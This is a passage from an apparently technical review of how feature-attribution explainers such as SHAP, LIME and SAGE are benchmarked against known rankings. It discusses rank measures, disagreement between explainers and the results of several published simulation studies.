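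Breaking ties by column number is worse, because benchmark formulas usually put the active variables in the first columns. Suppose a model fails to learn 2·x1·x2 + x3·x4 and an explainer gives all ten variables a score of zero. Software that breaks ties by column number would return x1 to x4 as the top four, giving the explainer a perfect precision of 1. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen prevent this by shuffling the positions of the active variables for every new dataset.

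Rank correlation is undefined when every score is equal. With the elastic net on the products-only function, this happened in 288 of 600 runs for the method that refits the model without each variable in turn, and the published averages cover only the other runs. Readers need these counts because the excluded runs are probably the ones in which the model found nothing.

Cutting a list off at k also raises the question of where to rank the variables left out. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) gives each of them the average of the remaining ranks, (d + k + 1)/2, and adds up the absolute differences in rank. In the six-variable example with k = 4, the total is 5 for method 1 and 4 for method 2. Without the cut-off, both totals are 4.

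### Null variables

Null variables can also push a correlation up. Suppose four of ten variables matter and six are null, the same proportion as in the datasets of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen. If an explainer ranks the four important variables in exactly the wrong order but keeps them all ahead of the nulls, its Spearman correlation over all ten variables is 0.75. Ranking the four in the right order would raise it only to 0.89, because the nulls tie in the true ranking but not in the explainer's. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether the explainer separated the important variables from the nulls.

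For this reason, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave the null variables out when they calculate rank correlations. They keep proxies in, since a proxy can have real importance under some definitions. In the example, leaving out the null variables gives a correlation of −1 for the reversed order and 1 for the correct one. But the restricted correlation can't detect a null variable that ranks above an active one, so it needs a second measure, such as F1.

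Katakam also reports the share of the total score that goes to variables with no true importance. Unlike precision, this share includes credit given to variables below the cut-off. On the linear task, LIME beats SHAP on precision (0.915 against 0.801) and on Spearman correlation, but gives a slightly larger share to variables with no true importance (17% against 16%). The difference in share is smaller than the variation between Katakam's four repetitions, so the methods are effectively tied on this measure, whereas LIME's lead in precision is about twice the variation.

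### Signs and sizes

Local scores can be negative, so a researcher has to decide whether −0.6 ranks above or below 0.5. Researchers usually rank local scores by absolute size, because a variable that lowers a prediction a lot matters as much as one that raises it by the same amount. Rankings based on a measure of predictive value, such as SAGE, should keep the sign. A negative score on such a measure means that the variable made the predictions worse, and ranking by absolute size would move a harmful variable towards the top.

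Ranking variables by the absolute size of their scores hides disagreement about direction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two explanations whose scores match in absolute size but not in sign. The Spearman correlation of the absolute sizes is 1.00, but the Pearson correlation of the signed scores is −0.83.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose two explainers give four variables these scores:

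- 0.90, 0.031, 0.030, 0.029
- 0.90, 0.029, 0.030, 0.031

The Spearman correlation is only 0.2, because the last three variables are in reverse order, but the Pearson correlation is almost exactly 1. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson, arguing that small amounts of noise in the scores shouldn't count as disagreement. But when one variable dominates in a benchmark, as x1 does in the nonlinear additive function, an explainer can get a Pearson correlation near 1 by finding only that variable.

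### What practitioners count as disagreement

The same measures can compare two explainers with each other, which is the only comparison possible when the truth is unknown. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began by asking users what they count as disagreement. They held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

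Of the 25 participants, 21 counted two explanations as disagreeing if they had different top variables, 19 if the top variables had opposite signs, 18 if the top variables were in a different order, and 16 if particular variables of interest, such as salary and credit score, were in a different order. Almost all (24) said the scores weren't comparable across methods, since LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

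Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. In the table, the chance levels assume random rankings and, where signs matter, random signs.

| Measure | Definition | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | variables in both top-k lists, divided by k | k/d |
| Rank agreement | variables in both lists at the same position, divided by k | 1/d |
| Sign agreement | variables in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | k/(2d) |
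| Signed rank agreement | variables in both lists with the same position and sign, divided by k | 1/(2d) |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of variables | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in a chosen set that both methods put in the same order | 0.5 |

If one of the two rankings is the true ranking, feature agreement is the same as precision at k, and rank agreement is the same as the exact-position measure from the example. *OpenXAI* uses several of these measures this way, with the coefficients of a logistic regression as the truth.

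The formula for pairwise rank agreement handles ties badly because the result depends on column order. For each pair, it records a 1 if the variable listed first is more important and a 0 otherwise, including when the two tie. If x1 and x2 tie in the truth, an explainer that puts x2 slightly ahead is counted as agreeing with the truth, and one that puts x1 slightly ahead is not. Leaving out tied pairs avoids this problem.

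The measures can give very different scores for the same pair of explanations, as in the *Titanic* example from Gosiewska and Biecek. With three variables and k = 3, LIME and SHAP have a feature agreement of 1 because both lists must contain all three variables. Their rank agreement and sign agreement are 0, their pairwise agreement is 1/3, and their rank correlation is −0.5.

### How often explainers disagree

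Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods in pairs. They used two tables, a collection of news articles and a set of images. One table, COMPAS, has seven variables about criminal defendants, and the other, German Credit, has 20 about loan applicants.

On a neural network trained on COMPAS, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise agreement than on the other four measures. But these two measures also have the highest chance levels. The study compared each method's top five variables (k = 5) out of seven, and two random lists of five have 5/7, or 0.71, of their variables in common on average. The overlap can't be below 0.6, because each list leaves out only two variables. A feature agreement of 0.8 would be only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

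The rank correlations are easier to interpret, because random rankings would have an average correlation of 0. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative in more than one row. Rank agreement also fell as k increased. Its chance level doesn't depend on k, so the methods agreed less about the lower positions than about the top.

Agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that identical rankings are less likely when there are more variables. The rank agreement expected by chance falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit, so some of the drop would occur even if the methods were equally good on both datasets. Krishna and colleagues also found that the methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression.

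Some of the disagreement arises because the methods are defined to measure different quantities. Plain gradients agreed strongly with smoothed gradients, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, which is also how LIME without bins differed from SHAP on x1·x2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes more generally that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

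Agreement between methods also depended on what counted as a variable. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images divided into regions, while Integrated Gradients and smoothed gradients, which are gradient-based methods that score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. Many gave reasons unrelated to the explanation itself, such as the method's theory or how recently it was published. Others picked the explanation that matched their intuition.

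### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) concludes that rank correlation can evaluate an explainer only when the true ranking is known. The study compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on models that classify text. The average Kendall correlation between methods, excluding pairs that are similar by design, was 0.43 for an older type of network and 0.11 for a transformer. If agreement between methods measured their quality, nearly all of them would have to be bad at explaining the transformer. Neely and colleagues reject that premise because several different rankings may describe a complicated model equally well.

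Two methods can both rank variables well and still agree poorly with each other. In the six-variable example, each method's ranking has a correlation of 0.886 with the true ranking, but the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.6 with each other because their errors differ. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that even similar explanations don't always produce correlated rankings.

High agreement is just as hard to interpret, because it can have at least three causes other than accuracy.

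One reason two methods can agree is that they compute the same thing. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* often found perfect agreement between two ways of estimating Shapley values, especially for the top variables. This is good evidence that both approximations work, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are the right measure of importance.

Two methods can also agree because they share a source of error. For example, LIME and SHAP agree about the linear regression that missed x1·x2, but both are wrong about the data.

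The third is a large k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) points out that agreement generally rises as k approaches the number of inputs, and that earlier studies of disagreement didn't account for this. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that a small k can leave out important inputs. Both papers choose k separately for each text from the pattern of its scores. The 2024 method looks for words that score higher than their neighbours, which wouldn't work for a data table because its columns have no natural order.

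Schwarzschild and colleagues raised agreement without changing the explainers. They trained neural networks both to be accurate and to make plain gradients agree with Integrated Gradients. On a table of Californian house prices, pairwise agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between LIME and smoothed gradients, which the training hadn't targeted, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks became slightly less accurate. They suggest that such training may push the network closer to a linear model, for which many definitions of importance coincide. Higher agreement can therefore mean that the choice of explainer matters less for that model.

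Disagreement between two methods is more informative than agreement when both estimate the same quantity with the same value function, because disagreement then means that at least one of them is inaccurate.

### How far the measures themselves disagree

Kara (2026), in *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, shows how much can depend on the measure. The study simulates data in which one label is rare and ranks six strategies for dealing with this by how well SHAP's scores survive them. It does so with 11 measures, then calculates the Kendall correlation between the rankings that each pair of measures produces. Five of the measures show the pattern:

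| | Spearman | Jaccard at 5 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 7 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Jaccard at 5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Recall at 7 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| L1 distance | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the scores and their true values, so it measures sizes instead of ranks. It has almost no relation to the rank-based measures. Its correlation with recall at 5 is −0.20, which means that the two measures rank the strategies in opposite order in nine of the 15 pairs formed by the six strategies. Changing only k, from 5 to 7, reverses four of the 15 comparisons.

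Measures based on ranks and measures based on sizes sometimes agree. Cosine similarity, which uses the sizes of the scores but ignores their overall scale, ranked the six strategies exactly as recall at 5 did. With only six strategies, reversing the order of one pair changes a correlation by 0.13, so the exact values would probably differ in another simulation. The table also compares strategies, not explainers. Still, reporting only L1 distance could lead to a very different conclusion from reporting only Spearman's correlation.

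Raw distances such as L1 are a poor way to compare LIME and SHAP because their scores are on different scales. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide each score by the sum of all the absolute scores before comparing sizes. This makes the totals equal, but LIME and SHAP still measure different things. Safer measures for comparing rankings are precision at k, where k is the number of active variables, the rank correlation among those variables, and the share of the total score that goes to null variables. Precision works equally well for pairs of variables if the method scores pairs. Confidence intervals for the ranks help show whether a swap between neighbouring variables is more than noise.

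## What benchmarks found for explanations of single predictions

SHAP has beaten LIME in most published tests of local explanations, although its lead is small or absent on functions without interactions. Part of the lead comes from reference scores that SHAP matches by design, and one of LIME's wins probably comes from lopsided data. A surprising result can come from the explainer, the reference ranking or the fitted model, and a short calculation often shows which one is responsible.

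### A pure interaction and a sum of squares

In 2018, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on each of their four functions and explained its predictions for 10,000 new rows per function. They ran LIME and Kernel SHAP with the default number of samples. The other methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepLIFT (which traces a network's output back through its layers) and their own method, L2X. L2X trains a second network to pick the most informative variables in each row, and they gave it the number of active variables. They scored each method by the median rank of the active variables and published the results as box plots.

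SHAP, DeepLIFT and L2X did best on XOR, whose log-odds are x1·x2. Every method came close to the best possible rank on orange skin, whose log-odds are a sum of four squares, and LIME and L2X varied least from row to row. L2X beat the other methods on the remaining two functions. Results on those two give little information about LIME and SHAP, because a single variable dominates one function and the paper gives two contradictory lists of active variables for the other.

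LIME's default settings may explain SHAP's advantage on XOR. Chen and colleagues mention no change to LIME's bins, so each variable in a product would get the binned coefficient derived earlier, whose size depends on the width of the weighting. The LIME software sets that width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of variables. With ten variables, the coefficient is only 0.03·m1·m2, where m1 and m2 are the averages of the two variables within their bins. The reference ranking can't explain the advantage, since it only requires x1 and x2 to rank above the eight null variables, and the fitted network is an unlikely cause because every method explained the same one.

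Suppose x1 and x2 both lie in the top quarter of the data, where the bin average is 1.27. LIME's coefficient is then about 0.05, while SHAP's score at x1 = x2 = 1.27 is 0.81. LIME's default of 5,000 copies leaves a sampling error of about 0.03 in each coefficient, so in roughly two thirds of such rows at least one of the eight null variables would exceed 0.05 by chance. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem with ten variables because its usual default of 2,068 subsets is enough to cover all 1,022 that keep some variables and drop others.

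The same bins help LIME on orange skin. The average of x1² is 1.86 in the two outer quarters of the data and 0.14 in the two inner ones. Comparing any quarter with the other three gives a coefficient of either 1.14 or −1.14, so on the log-odds scale an active variable never scores near zero. SHAP's score for x1 is x1² − 1, which is zero when x1 is 1 or −1, so a null variable can rank above x1 in those rows. LIME's stability on orange skin and its weakness on XOR could therefore both come from the default bins, and either result might not hold without them.

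### Five measures and several different winners

Liu and colleagues (2021) showed how much the order of methods can depend on the measure. Their main table uses the additive function

sin(x1) + |x2| + x3² + exp(x4),

with five normal inputs that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The fifth input is absent from the formula, so it is a proxy. They trained a neural network on 1,000 rows, explained 100 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. They then simulated a wine-quality and a forest-fire dataset, copying the correlations of the real tables and taking the labels from a model of the real data, and explained a decision tree trained on each.

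They used five measures:

- Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores and the change in output when each variable in turn gives way to values that are likely given the others.
- Monotonicity checks whether the changes in output follow the order of the scores as variables enter one by one.
- ROAR (remove and retrain) makes a similar check with models retrained after the top variables have gone.
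- The Shapley measure is the correlation with exact conditional Shapley values.
- Infidelity is the error in predicting how the output responds to noise, so lower is better.

Each cell below gives SHAP's score first and LIME's second.

| Measure | Additive function | Simulated wine | Simulated forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.651 / 0.524 | 0.534 / 0.368 | 0.571 / 0.449 |
| Monotonicity | 0.537 / 0.517 | 0.549 / 0.547 | 0.591 / 0.598 |
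| ROAR | 0.455 / 0.432 | 0.780 / 0.738 | 0.615 / 0.616 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.810 / 0.711 | 0.825 / 0.745 | 0.870 / 0.779 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.050 / 0.053 | 0.234 / 0.234 | 0.075 / 0.077 |

SHAP leads clearly on faithfulness and on the Shapley measure in all three columns. Most of the other differences are no larger than the variation between trials.

The best overall method on the additive function depended on the measure. SHAPR, a version of Kernel SHAP that uses conditional replacement, scored best on faithfulness, ROAR and the Shapley measure. MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to rows that a random forest treats as similar, had the lowest infidelity. Break Down scored best on monotonicity, although its correlation with the exact Shapley values was −0.127, the worst of any method.

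Some of these wins follow from how the methods are defined. The exact Shapley values use conditional replacement, so they give the fifth variable credit that marginal SHAP and LIME, by design, do not. SHAPR's score of 0.930 on this measure shows that it estimates conditional Shapley values well, but it is little evidence that conditional values are the right ones to use.

Monotonicity barely separated the methods. Random scores got 0.525, and all the real explainers got between 0.517 and 0.562. The paper also describes the metric as rewarding a large change followed by a smaller one, but its formula counts the reverse. Infidelity failed to detect the damage when Selbæk and Hammer deliberately shuffled an explanation's effects across each variable's values.

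L2X performed best in the 2018 study, but in Liu and colleagues' benchmark it did no better than random scores on faithfulness and the Shapley measure. They trained it on 1,000 rows and note that the original study used a million. The smaller training set is therefore a more likely cause of the poor result than the new functions.

Correlation lowered most methods' faithfulness, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99. The reference probably causes much of that fall. With five variables correlated this strongly, any four explain about 99% of the variance in the fifth. Faithfulness then depends on how far a variable's value is from the one the other four predict, and neither LIME nor marginal SHAP measures that difference.

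The additive function also has no interactions, so it can't be used to test how any method handles them. Liu and colleagues include one formula that does have an interaction, a linear function whose weights reverse when the sum of the inputs changes sign, but report its results only in charts.

### Two thousand random formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested interactions on a much larger scale. They randomly generated 2,000 formulas from sums, products, quotients, powers, logarithms and similar operations, each with 2 to 1,024 variables. Some variables had no effect on the output, and interactions involved two or three variables. The inputs were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The explainers queried the formulas directly, so model error could not affect the results.

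*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes the settings of the same experiment more fully. LIME ran without binning the variables, used 5,000 copies of each row, and could include every variable in its explanation. Kernel SHAP used a background sample condensed to 100 points.

The reference is each term's contribution to the formula's output. For x1·x2 + x3 at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the product contributes 0.2 and x3 contributes 0.1. Neither LIME nor SHAP scores a product directly, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the scores of x1 and x2 and compare the total with 0.2. They merge terms that share variables into one group. They measure error by the Euclidean distance between the explanation's contributions and the reference contributions, and by the cosine distance, which ignores overall magnitude.

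SHAP came closest to the truth on both measures. Every method got worse with more variables, more interactions and higher-order interactions. LIME ranked above MAPLE on one measure and below it on the other.

#### Why SHAP had an advantage

Exact SHAP scores would have no error in this test for any formula. With independent inputs and marginal replacement, the scores of the variables in a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back, which gives the reference value.

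This correction is not applied to LIME's scores. LIME calculates a variable's contribution as its coefficient times its value, and does not assign the intercept to any variable. For example, the term exp(x4) contributes 1 at x4 = 0. The SHAP score is 1 − 1.175 = −0.175, and adding back the average of 1.175 gives 1. LIME's contribution is 0 however accurate the coefficient is, because the coefficient is multiplied by zero. For a product, a narrow LIME fit counts the interaction twice, as it did for x1·x2 at (3, 0.5). LIME's errors in this test therefore come from both sampling noise and a different definition of contribution, while SHAP's come only from computation.

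The same reasoning explains why SHAP got worse with more variables and interactions. On an additive function, the worth of a subset is exactly the sum of a separate amount for each variable, and the regression in Kernel SHAP recovers those amounts from any sufficiently varied sample of subsets. With interactions, the fit is no longer exact, so the result depends on which subsets the software draws. With 64 variables, it draws a few thousand of about 2 × 10¹⁹ subsets. The decline is a reason to compute SHAP more carefully, and doesn't show that Shapley values describe interactions badly.

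Results on fitted models agree with this account. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models and neural networks with a known additive structure on three real datasets. SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth was at most 0.003 in all six cases. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the Boston house price data, it was 0.709 for the additive model and 0.182 for the network.

#### Missing explanations and untested splits

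LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, against 91% for SHAP. Many formulas are undefined for some inputs, as a logarithm is for negative numbers, and the random copies LIME generates can include such inputs. Most fitted models, such as decision trees, accept any number, so LIME wouldn't fail this often on them. When there were many variables, LIME succeeded mainly on the simpler formulas. This biases the averages in LIME's favor, so SHAP's true lead may be larger than the published one.

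SHAPR also did worse than ordinary SHAP here, the opposite of its result in the study by Liu and colleagues. This may be because the inputs here were independent, so SHAPR had to estimate a dependence that didn't exist, whereas the inputs in that study had a correlation of 0.5.

The test doesn't check how a method divides an interaction between its variables. If an explainer gave x1 a score of 0.2 and x2 a score of 0 in the example above, the total would still be right. In one published example, x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1, both variables fall into a single group, and SHAP's average cosine distance was 0.492. Since the test checks only the group's total, that error must come from the averages, the background sample or the software, not from an unfair split. Carmichael and Scheirer say that their test can expose a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful to every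 model.

### Two variables that should tie

A direct test of the split needs a function with two equally important variables. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, used one such function, XOR, whose label is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds, one on X1 and the other on X2. They also used NOT, whose label depends on X1 alone. For each function, they generated 12 datasets of 1,000 rows, with correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 and with none, a quarter or half of the labels flipped. They explained decision trees of at most two levels using LIME, three versions of SHAP and two other methods, and rescaled the absolute scores in each explanation to add up to 1.

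The reference score for XOR is 0.5 for each variable, because a correct prediction needs both. All three versions of SHAP gave X1 a higher score than X2. LIME gave the two variables similar scores, so it appears clearly better than SHAP on this pure interaction.

#### The data were not symmetric

Kernel, Sampling and Tree SHAP compute their scores in different ways but agreed closely, so sampling error is an unlikely cause. The inputs are a more likely cause, because Ayad and colleagues drew the two variables with different means, 0 and 1. If X1 has mean 0, X2 has mean 1, they are independent, and each condition is that the variable is above zero, then X1 meets its condition in 50% of rows and X2 in 84%.

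Consider a row where both conditions hold, so the label is negative and a perfect model outputs 0.

| Known variables | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| X1 | 0.16 |
| X2 | 0.50 |
| both | 0 |

Knowing that X1 meets its condition makes a positive label unlikely, because X2 usually meets its condition too. Knowing X2 alone tells us nothing, because X1 is equally likely to go either way. The SHAP scores are

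- X1: [(0.16 − 0.50) + (0 − 0.50)]/2 = −0.42,
- X2: [(0.50 − 0.50) + (0 − 0.16)]/2 = −0.08.

X1 gets 84% of the total here. The shares reverse when X2 is below zero, but that happens in only 16% of rows, so X1 gets 73% on average. Exact SHAP on a perfect model would favour X1.

Ayad and colleagues don't state the cut-off of zero, but the trees' importance scores fit it well. A variable's importance score is the total amount by which its splits reduce the mixture of labels. With the means above, splitting on X1 and then on X2 would give scores of 0.47 and 0.53, close to the reported 0.44 and 0.56 for uncorrelated, noise-free data. In a truly symmetric XOR, the first split would hardly reduce the mixture, and the second variable would get nearly all the importance. The greater importance SHAP gives X1 is therefore probably correct for these data, and the error is in the reference.

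#### LIME also gave an irrelevant variable credit

LIME's even split on XOR is weaker evidence than it appears, because LIME also gave X1 and X2 similar scores on NOT, where the noise-free trees had an importance of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. A method that always splits its score evenly will get a symmetric function right without detecting anything. Ayad and colleagues advise against LIME for data with irrelevant variables.

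That result is surprising because LIME should give a variable that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The rescaling may explain this. A tree with one split gives a constant output on each side of the split, so a local fit far from the split can give both variables coefficients near zero. If the coefficients are 0.002 and 0.001, rescaling turns them into 67% and 33%.

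For the function |x1 + x2|, LIME can even rank a null variable first. In the row (1, −1) the sum is zero, and any movement away from zero raises the output. With symmetric copies, LIME's coefficients for both active variables are therefore zero apart from sampling noise, which alone decides how they rank against a null variable x3. SHAP ranks the variables correctly in this row. With standard normal inputs the average output is 1.13 and the prediction is 0, so x1 and x2 each get −0.56 and x3 gets zero. LIME's coefficients correctly reflect the lack of a consistent slope around this row, but the resulting ranking is meaningless.

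Two other features of the study make its averages harder to interpret. A third of the datasets have half their labels flipped, which destroys any relation between inputs and outcome, and the trees for those datasets were right between 48% and 58% of the time. For NOT, the reference also gives X2 an importance equal to its correlation with X1. At a correlation of 0.9, X2 gets almost as much importance as X1 even though the noise-free tree ignores X2, so an explainer that described this tree perfectly would score badly.

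### Local scores against a global ranking

A benchmark can also go wrong by using one ranking for every row. The underlying problem, described in *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025), is that a global linear approximation of a model has the same weights in every row and so can't describe the model's local behaviour. The paper's method, ILLUME, tries to combine global and local approximations. It trains a network that gives each row its own linear transformation of the inputs, then fits one simple model to the transformed data.

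When local scores are judged against a global ranking, correct explanations count as errors. The two functions below show how large this effect can be. The inputs are independent standard normals, the fitted model is perfect, and neither explainer has any sampling noise. LIME uses no bins and a very narrow neighbourhood. The last two columns give the share of data rows in which each method's top variable is also the most important one globally.

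| Function | Most important globally | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1·x2 + 0.5·x3 | x1 and x2, tied | 54% | 96% |
| 3 if x1 > 0, plus x2 | x1 | 87% | 0% |

In the first function, SHAP gives x1 and x2 a score of x1·x2 each and gives x3 a score of 0.5·x3. The product is often small, so x3 rightly ranks first in 46% of rows. LIME's coefficients are 2·x2, 2·x1 and 0.5, so x3 ranks first only when x1 and x2 are both between −0.25 and 0.25. The second function changes with x1 only at x1 = 0, so LIME gives x1 a score of zero in practically every row. SHAP gives x1 a score of 1.5 or −1.5, which is larger in magnitude than x2's score in most rows.

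LIME thus goes from a large lead to a score of zero, although neither method is wrong. When a published table shows LIME far ahead on one formula and failing completely on the next, readers should first check whether the reference changes between the rows.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), whose adjustable functions appeared above, measure how well a model's predictions can be reconstructed from its explanations, without using a reference ranking. For each variable, they plot the local scores against the variable's values, average the scores within 20 bins, and join the averages into a curve. To predict a new row, they read each variable's curve at the row's value and add the readings to a constant. They report R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that this sum reproduces.

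SHAP scores can be used directly in the curves. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so Selbæk and Hammer first multiplied each one by the variable's distance from its mean. They ran LIME without binning the variables, on 1,000 copies of each row, and SHAP with marginal replacement. They also tested partial dependence curves and accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE builds a curve from small changes in a variable among rows with similar values of it.

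The comparison of SHAP and LIME used 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. In the second column of results, a regression can rescale each curve before the curves are added together.

| Method | R², curves as they are | R², curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP leads LIME by 0.258 before the curves are rescaled and by 0.061 after, so most of LIME's deficit comes from a difference in scale. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this difference to the penalty in LIME's regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero. If that shrinkage affected all variables equally, it would not change a measure based on ranks.

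#### Correlation changes the order

SHAP's lead over partial dependence comes from the real data, where variables are correlated. It did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. On the five synthetic designs with independent inputs, it did slightly worse every time, by 0.005 on average.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model, so another method can beat it only by chance. The proof does not apply when the inputs are correlated. In that case, averaging SHAP scores over rows with similar values can capture some of the dependence.

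To check that this averaging step wasn't producing SHAP's advantage, they applied it to the model's own predictions, without any explanations. The resulting curves reached an average R² of 0.781 after rescaling, below SHAP's 0.823. Replacing marginal with conditional Tree SHAP made almost no difference on the tree-based models.

The kind of model mattered too. At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled partial dependence curves reproduced 91% of the variance of random forests and 89% of that of boosted trees, but only 54% for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that neural networks extrapolate wildly when partial dependence gives them combinations of values that never occur in the data. Trees can only return values learned from real rows. Marginal SHAP and LIME also query such combinations, so a comparison on correlated data may give different results for a network than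 for a forest.

#### Interactions cancel out of this test

The designs vary the strength of the interactions, but a method can't score higher on this measure for handling them well. For x1·x2 with independent inputs centred on zero, SHAP gives x1 a score of x1·x2/2, which averages zero over rows with the same x1. The SHAP curve is therefore as flat as the partial dependence curve, and neither method reproduces any of the variance.

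Local SHAP scores contain the interaction, but averaging them removes it. When inputs are independent and interactions account for 75% of the variance, no sum of single-variable curves can reach an R² much above 0.25. The near tie between SHAP and partial dependence on these designs therefore shows that they agree about the additive part of a model, but it isn't evidence that they divide interactions equally well.

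### Which differences recur

| Study | Type of function | Leader | LIME or SHAP ahead | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | XOR, a pure interaction | SHAP, DeepLIFT and L2X | SHAP | median rank |
| Chen and colleagues | orange skin, additive in log-odds | all close, L2X and LIME most stable | LIME, slightly | median rank |
| Liu and colleagues | additive, correlated inputs | changes with the measure | SHAP, clearly on two of five | five measures |
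| Carmichael and Scheirer | random formulas, many with interactions | SHAP | SHAP | distance from true contributions |
| Ayad and colleagues | XOR with unequal means | LIME | LIME | closeness to an even split |
| Ayad and colleagues | NOT, one active variable | no clear leader | SHAP | credit to the irrelevant variable |
| Selbæk and Hammer | real data, correlated inputs | SHAP | SHAP | R² of the rebuilt predictions |
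| Selbæk and Hammer | synthetic, independent inputs | partial dependence, by 0.005 over SHAP | not compared here | R² of the rebuilt predictions |

The most common finding is that SHAP does better than LIME on functions with strong interactions. This happened on XOR in 2018, on the random formulas, and in Katakam's interaction task. The 2018 result is the best evidence of the three for comparing rankings, because its reference only separates active from null variables and doesn't favour Shapley values. It may still be due more to LIME's default bins and weighting than to LIME itself. The exception is the XOR test by Ayad and colleagues, where the unequal means probably explain SHAP's apparent error.

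Neither LIME nor SHAP is consistently better on additive functions. LIME was slightly more stable on orange skin and did better on Katakam's linear task, while SHAP did better on the additive function of Liu and colleagues. These differences are small enough that changing the inputs, settings or measure could reverse them.

LIME also tends to do worse when the measure depends on the size of the scores. Rescaling removed about three quarters of its deficit in Selbæk and Hammer's study, and the distances Carmichael and Scheirer used penalise it for leaving constants in the intercept. Those two results are less relevant than the rankings on XOR to someone who only needs to know which variables matter most.

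## What benchmarks found for rankings over a whole dataset

The five benchmarks in this section compare global rankings from SAGE, Shapley effects and mean absolute SHAP with each other and with rankings from methods that shuffle a variable or refit the model. None includes a global ranking based on LIME's scores. SAGE usually finds interacting variables if the fitted model has learned the interaction. Several apparent failures of Shapley methods were caused by the model or by differences in how importance was defined.

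### A product with a redundant pair and a proxy

The simulation by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen is the most informative of the five, with 48 scenarios repeated 50 times each. Besides active, proxy and null variables, it includes redundant pairs, in which two correlated variables enter the formula only through their average. Both variables in a pair are active, but each can partly replace the other.

With ten variables, the products-only function is a single product,

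Y = ½·(A + A′)·B + noise,

where A and A′ are a redundant pair. The data also contain Q, a proxy for B, and six null variables. With 50 variables there are five products, 15 active variables, five proxies and 30 null variables.

The formula gives the value of every subset, so the correct scores for the ten-variable case are easy to compute. The table gives them as percentages of the signal's variance. The correlation is that between the two variables in each pair, A with A′ and B with Q.

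| Correlation | Shapley: B | Shapley: A and A′, each | Shapley: Q | Loss without B | Loss without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 23% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the proxy should get almost as much Shapley credit as A. A method that refits the model without A has to detect a loss of only 5%.

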